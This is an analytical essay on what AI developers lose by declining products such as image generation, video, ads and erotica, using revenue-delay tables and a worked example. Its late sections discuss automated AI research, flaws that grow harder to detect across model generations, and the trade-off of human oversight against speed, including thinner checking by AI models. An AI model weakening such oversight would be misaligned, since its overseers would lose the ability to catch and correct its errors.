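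Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of the first half of 2025. In the third quarter it grew 47 percent over the second, a rate that would multiply revenue by about 4.6 over a year. These two rates and a much slower one, doubling every year, cover most of what Anthropic has experienced or might soon expect.

| Revenue the product would have added | Delay if revenue grows 14-fold a year | 4.6-fold | 2-fold |
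|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days |
| 5% | 7 days | 12 days | 26 days |
| 10% | 13 days | 23 days | 50 days |

If Anthropic had won all of Midjourney's 2025 sales, using the highest estimate, then at the growth rate of early 2026 its revenue would have been about 14 days ahead of its actual path. Adding all of Synthesia's revenue and the full increase in X and Grok subscriptions would bring the lead to about 27 days. OpenAI's revenue is growing more slowly, from about $13 billion to a projected $35 billion in a year. Winning all of ElevenLabs' business would have put OpenAI about a week ahead.

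The exception is 2024, when Anthropic was still small. Its sales grew nearly twelvefold the following year, so additional revenue equal to Midjourney's would have put it almost three months ahead. A fifth of Midjourney's revenue, which is more realistic, would have put it three weeks ahead.

These are delays in revenue. The delay in Anthropic's models would probably be shorter, because investors supply so much of its money. The formula also counts all of a product's sales as a loss, not just the profit.

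### Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter

Delays get longer as growth slows, and Anthropic's growth has slowed. Nolan reports that its revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third. Without $600 million in price cuts and discounts, the third-quarter figure would have been about 52 percent. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the third quarter was also the first on record in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion.

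Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons, and he expects growth to pick up in the fourth. Parekh notes that Anthropic itself expects growth to slow, possibly significantly. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic would take in $193.6 billion over the next four quarters if it keeps growing at the third quarter's pace, but only $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing. The lower figure is 2.3 times the revenue of the previous four quarters, so the column for doubling may soon be the most realistic.

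When growth slows, lost revenue takes longer to replace, but Anthropic's larger size partly offsets this because the same product is a smaller share of its revenue. A product that earns $500 million would have added 11 percent to Anthropic's revenue in 2025, an increase that took two weeks at the growth rate that followed. In 2026 the same product would add 1 percent, which would take about five days of growth even if revenue only doubled each year.

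### If refusing a product slows growth

The formula assumes that refusing a product leaves the growth rate unchanged. If refusing it also slowed growth, the penalty would increase each year. For example, if Anthropic's yearly growth fell from 14-fold to 12-fold, its revenue would be 14 percent lower after one year and 27 percent lower after two. It would be 23 days behind after the first year and 45 days behind after the second. If growth were unchanged, refusing a product that would have added 10 percent to revenue would leave revenue 9 percent lower after both one year and two.

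Even smaller drops in growth can delay a slow-growing company. A developer whose annual growth fell from 2-fold to 1.9-fold would be 29 days behind after a year.

Nobody could detect the effect of declined products on Anthropic's growth from its accounts, because new models, prices and competition have changed that growth far more from one quarter to the next. The best anyone can do is ask which declined products might have brought in the users, data or investors that a developer needs to grow.

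Image generation is the strongest candidate for a product that was costly to decline, because it has attracted so many users. OpenAI, which earns much of its money from consumers, would probably have grown more slowly without it. Anthropic had less to lose, since roughly 70 percent of its current revenue comes from customers it already had a year earlier. Still, missing out on new customers also reduces revenue in later years, and someone who first tried Claude for pictures might later have recommended it at work.

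Refusing advertising could also become more costly if ad revenue keeps growing faster than Anthropic's revenue, because the share Anthropic forgoes would then rise each year. The formula applies the same growth rate to the declined product and the rest of the business, but OpenAI's advertising run-rate tripled in about three months, partly because of the holidays.

The argument that developers lost useful data is weaker. OpenAI still learns from more than 150 million people who talk or dictate to ChatGPT each week, so it lost little information about speech by keeping voice cloning from the public. Companions and erotica produce long, personal conversations, which are probably of little use for training a model to do the programming and office work that businesses pay for. Video data might be more useful, but OpenAI kept its research on simulating the physical world when it closed Sora.

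There is little sign that these refusals drove investors away. Some of OpenAI's investors objected to erotica, and Anthropic's share sale in November broke records.

Refusing a product can also speed up growth by freeing staff and chips. OpenAI hoped for this when it paused its "side quests" in March 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). If this raised a developer's annual growth from 4.6-fold to 4.7-fold, revenue would be 2 percent higher after a year. That would offset declining a product that would have added 2 percent, the share in the table for both advertising and voice cloning.

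### How a shortage of compute reduces the penalty

When a developer doesn't have enough chips to serve all its existing customers, a new product would take chips from products that are already selling. Declining the new product therefore costs the developer less than the revenue that product would have earned.

Anthropic was short of compute in 2026. In April, Fortune (2026) reported a series of outages and stricter limits on use at peak hours. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic told subscribers they would reach those limits faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate plans. In a statement to Fortune (2026) later that month, the company admitted demand had "stretched" its infrastructure.

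The shortage sent some business to rivals. In May Anthropic let subscribers use the outside tools again, but with a separate monthly credit, and OpenAI tried to lure away heavy users, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62 percent of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini, according to Patience. These answers include limits that come with cheaper plans, so they overstate the shortage of chips. But Claude's customers were evidently more constrained than its rivals' customers, and an image generator would have constrained them further.

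OpenAI also had to choose between products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the company moved Sora's chips to a new model for coding and business products before it announced the app's closure. OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models, according to The Decoder. Friar called compute "the scarcest resource in AI" that January, though she added that OpenAI sometimes has more capacity than its customers use.

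Revenue per dollar of compute gives a rough idea of what the chips were worth in other uses. Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned a little over two dollars, according to a calculation from the S-1 in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter.

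Those figures are averages, and they include the cost of training new models. A decision about one more product depends on the revenue from additional chips. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's compute spending rose by about $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, or roughly $1.26 in added revenue for each added dollar of compute spending. This ratio is a crude guide, since some of the spending was for models that were not yet on sale.

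By that measure, Sora was a very poor use of scarce chips. An image generator would have done better. Suppose Anthropic had sold $100 million of images a year using $60 million of compute. If those chips would otherwise have brought in $1.26 in sales per dollar of compute, Anthropic would have lost about $75 million in other sales, for a net gain of only about $25 million. The $100 million in forgone revenue would therefore be about four times the real loss from not selling images.

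SpaceX rented out scarce chips, which gave them a market price. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AI companions could not have earned nearly as much.

A chip shortage offsets much less of the loss from declining ads, voice cloning or written erotica, because these need little compute. A rich developer can also still expand during a shortage. Anthropic could have bought more short-term capacity for a new product, though at a high price.

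The offset will shrink if supply catches up with demand. Anthropic owes its suppliers about $70 billion over the next 12 months, and Patience points out that nobody outside the company knows how much of the capacity this money buys is already running. If the rest arrives on time and demand is lower than expected, Anthropic could have idle chips, and declining an image generator would then cost it nearly all of the forgone sales.

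## Do these cases show that a developer could forgo a core capability?

The cases show that a developer can turn down a few percent of its revenue and stay at the frontier, but not that it could give up coding or automated AI research. Most refusals cost little, partly because the developer could earn more by using the same staff and chips for coding. A developer that gave up coding would lose both its coding income and that more profitable use for staff and chips freed by other refusals.

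### The optimistic inference

People who want developers to hold back dangerous capabilities can make a hopeful argument from these cases. Developers declined or dropped products that rivals sold at a profit, yet they stayed at the frontier. In November 2026, Anthropic had the top-ranked model, though it sells no images, video or ads. Commercial pressure must therefore leave developers some choice about what they sell. If so, they could choose to forgo a dangerous capability, even one that earns a lot of money.

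The argument holds up fairly well until its last step. Anthropic is a counterexample to the claim that any developer that refuses income will fall behind. But the last step moves from products worth a few percent of revenue to capabilities worth a large share of it, and absorbing the smaller loss doesn't show that a developer could absorb the larger one.

### Cheap refusals and missing failures

Developers tend to refuse business they can do without. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies is one of the costlier examples, at perhaps 4 to 7 percent of revenue. Even the limits on main models, such as Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, left developers with nearly everything they had to sell. No frontier developer has given up its best-selling product, so these cases don't show what would happen to one that did.

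Managers can misjudge what they can spare, though. When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, it couldn't know how far the government would go in response. Its finance chief later warned of a multibillion-dollar loss, which could have been roughly a tenth of the revenue Anthropic had expected that year. So at least one developer has risked a sizeable loss over a refusal, although risking a tenth of revenue is very different from accepting the certain loss of half.

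The cases also leave out any developer that failed because it refused too much. If ten start-ups turned down a lucrative product and eight ran out of money, a survey of today's frontier developers would include only the two survivors, and refusing would look harmless. Search advertising supported Google through its late start in chatbots, but a small company without a patient investor might not have survived one.

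Few companies have ever been at the frontier, and journalists watch them closely, so they would probably have noticed if one had collapsed because it refused to sell a product. xAI, which has struggled to win customers from its rivals, sold more of the disputed products than any of them. This is somewhat reassuring about large developers, but much less so about start-ups that never got near the frontier, since an investor who rejects a founder as too scrupulous has little reason to announce it.

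### Coding as the explanation for Anthropic's growth

Anthropic's growth came mainly from coding, and it was so fast that almost any loss from not having an image generator would be hard to detect. The same is true of any gain from keeping chips for coding that image generation would have used.

Specialisation may have caused some of Anthropic's growth, in which case declining other products helped the company. *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on the conflict between Anthropic's mission and its business, reports an internal claim that Anthropic earns 2.1 times as much revenue per dollar of compute as its largest rival. Outsiders can't check that number, but OpenAI evidently saw value in specialising, because it closed Sora and cut other side projects partly to compete with Anthropic.

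The specialisation argument counts against giving up coding, because a developer that gives up its speciality has to move its engineers and chips to work that it does less well or that pays less.

### Refusals that are also good business

The question can mean either whether a developer could afford to forgo a core capability or whether it would be willing to. A refusal that also makes business sense is poor evidence of willingness, because the developer did not have to choose between its principles and its income. OpenAI closed Sora when the app was losing money, and Anthropic's lack of an image model suited its focus on products for work. The State of AI argues that even Anthropic's warnings about existential risk have cost it little and have helped distinguish it from its competitors.

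An optimist can answer that motives don't matter if the aim is only to find out what a developer can afford. On that view, a reputation for restraint is welcome even if it is partly marketing, because it reduces what the developer loses by refusing. Such a reputation does seem to help with hiring. The same article describes a recruit, Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

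There is less evidence that restraint wins business customers. *Two Anthropics* attributes Anthropic's contracts in regulated industries to head-to-head comparisons between competing products, which suggests that performance mattered most, though a bank or a drug company might well prefer a cautious supplier. The essay treats safety as a handicap because it exposes the company to legal disputes, slows some releases and reduces the number of customers it can serve. Its most likely scenario was that Anthropic would lose ground in capability to less constrained rivals, but this had not happened by late November.

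A developer also needs a product to sell before its reputation can bring in revenue. A hospital may trust a careful developer more than a careless one, but it can't buy a coding assistant that the careful developer has stopped selling.

### The claim that only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

Some critics of AI companies think large refusals are impossible. Only the largest technology companies and investors can supply the money and chips needed to train a leading model, and they have to justify the expense. If they thought a developer might spend billions on a model and then withhold it out of altruism, they would do better to support a less scrupulous developer or build their own model. A cautious developer must therefore act like any other profit-seeking company or lose its funding. On this view, a company will abandon an unusual corporate structure or a voluntary safety policy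 once it interferes with profit.

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer and supplier of compute, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and within days the board agreed to reinstate him.

Strictly speaking, the critics' claim is false. Anthropic turned away several hundred million dollars from Chinese-controlled companies and kept its limits on military use, and investors still gave it more money than ever. Those investors also have limited power to overrule its managers. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe a special share that gives the founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters put to shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the directors. Another class of shares, held mainly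 by business partners, normally carries no votes.

One section of Mowshowitz's commentary on the filing is titled "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation supports that description, but the law doesn't specify how much profit its directors should give up.

Suppliers can have great influence over a developer without holding votes. Rijo reports that Anthropic's compute commitments had reached $895.4 billion by early November. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's warning that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on other agreements, force it to repay debts early and put its access to compute at risk. A developer with commitments like these can give up a minor product, but it will struggle to meet them without its main source of income.

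Several of the cases fit the critics' account quite well. OpenAI's investors opposed erotica because it offered too little profit for the risk, so the pursuit of profit led to a refusal. A determined critic could explain Anthropic's refusals the same way, as investments in its reputation. But if every refusal counts as profit-seeking in the long run, no evidence could count against the critics' claim.

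Anthropic's safety policy is harder for the optimists to explain, because the company made the kind of retreat critics expected. In February 2026 it dropped a firm commitment to pause development under certain conditions, according to the newsletter Memorandum. The new policy calls for a pause only if both Anthropic is leading the frontier and there is a material risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone while less careful developers continued would not make the world safer.

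The critics could be right that no developer will forgo a core capability but wrong that investors are what prevents it. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the document that sets out Claude's intended character, in which Anthropic calls its own existence a "calculated bet" that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. A developer that believes this has a reason to keep any capability it needs to stay at the frontier, even if its shareholders don't care about profit.

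### What Anthropic has told investors about automating research

In automated AI research, a model writes the code for an experiment, runs it, studies the results and suggests what to try next. If this leads to a better model, that model can do the next round faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that handing a growing share of this work to AI is already speeding the work up. The company uses "recursive self-improvement" for the possible end point, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. The company has not reached that point and doesn't regard it as inevitable.

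Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that "closing the loop" in this way is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Mills reports that Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. Nolan quotes a passage from the filing on Claude's growing part in the company's research, "including our safety research". Anthropic does not say in either passage that it needs automation to survive. But if automation produces better models sooner, a company that needs the best models can hardly forgo it while its competitors use it.

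Anthropic also presents automation to investors as a danger. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that flaws in one Claude model could pass into the next and grow harder to detect with each version. Anthropic also might not notice a speed-up in its research "until after it has occurred". In an amendment of 2 November, it disclosed that this had already happened (凤凰网, *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前*, 2026). It added that it might soon reach the threshold its own safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. In another amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

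The 2 November amendment also contains the closest thing to a refusal of a core capability. Anthropic does not plan to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in control of the process.

Anthropic's promise to supervise automated research is a statement of intent, and it requires no sacrifice while Claude can't do the whole job. Later, the sacrifice will depend on how much human checking slows the work. Suppose Claude needs a week for each round of research and people need a day to review it. Oversight then makes each round about 14 percent longer. If Claude later needs only an hour and the review still takes a day, each round takes 25 hours instead of one. Supervision therefore slows research proportionally more as automation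 improves. Anthropic could save time by checking only some of the rounds, or by having other AI models do the checking, but people would then understand less of the work.

The S-1 may understate what Anthropic would be willing to give up. Companies usually have reason to exaggerate their principles, but a company selling shares has to reassure investors who want a return. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, but also concluded from it that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own. About a month later, Anthropic postponed its next model's training by six weeks without waiting for anyone else. That is a short delay, though, and the company is still using AI in its research.

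### A worked example: losing half the revenue

Nobody outside Anthropic knows coding's exact share of its revenue, so an invented developer makes a clearer example. This developer takes in $40 billion a year, with $20 billion from coding, $2 billion (5 percent) from video and $18 billion from everything else. It spends $24 billion a year on compute, and its contracts commit it to paying $16 billion of that. Its other costs are $10 billion, which leaves a profit of $6 billion.

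If the developer gives up video and saves nothing on compute, its profit falls to $4 billion. If it gives up coding, its revenue falls to $20 billion. It can cancel the $8 billion of compute it hasn't committed to, but its costs are still $26 billion, so it loses $6 billion a year. A developer with Anthropic's savings could bear such losses for years, but it would be spending money it had raised to build better models, and its investors would be less eager to provide more.

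If the developer's revenue would otherwise double every year, then by the delay formula, giving up video would set it back 27 days and giving up coding would set it back a year. Coding brings in ten times as much revenue as video, but giving it up causes more than 13 times the delay.

That comparison assumes that growth continues at the same rate, which is plausible for video but not for coding. Suppose the developer also stops using AI to write code for its own research, and that the AI had made this research 1.5 times as fast. It now makes eight months' progress in a year, so it falls another four months behind every year. Weaker models attract fewer customers, so the developer has less money for chips. The table assumes that, as a result, its revenue grows 1.5-fold a year instead of doubling.

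| | Gives up nothing | Gives up video | Gives up coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the start | $40 billion | $38 billion | $20 billion |
| After one year | $80 billion | $76 billion | $30 billion |
| After two years | $160 billion | $152 billion | $45 billion |
| Delay after two years | None | 27 days | 22 months |

After two years, the developer without video still has 95 percent of the revenue it would otherwise have had, while the developer without coding has 28 percent. The drop in growth is a guess, and without it the delay would stay at 12 months. But the estimate also leaves out the loss of customers who bought coding and office tools together and would now buy both from a rival.

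A developer could stop selling coding tools without giving up their use in research, or the reverse. If it only stopped selling them, it would lose $20 billion a year and keep its research speed. If it kept selling them but barred AI from its own research, it would keep the $20 billion at first and then lose customers as its models fell behind. The second choice does more to address the danger of runaway self-improvement and costs less in the first year, but none of the refusals so far resembles it.

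The developer could recover some money by renting out its idle chips, as SpaceX does. It would break even with $6 billion a year in rent. But the most likely renters are rival developers, who would use the chips to sell coding tools to the customers it had given up, so the world would have about as much AI coding as before.

An agreement among developers would prevent only some of these losses. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic supports a pause in AI development only if several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stop under the same conditions. If all developers gave up coding at once, customers would have nowhere else to go, and no developer would fall behind another. But developers would still have to pay for the chips they had ordered, so the invented developer would keep losing $6 billion a year unless it rented its chips out.
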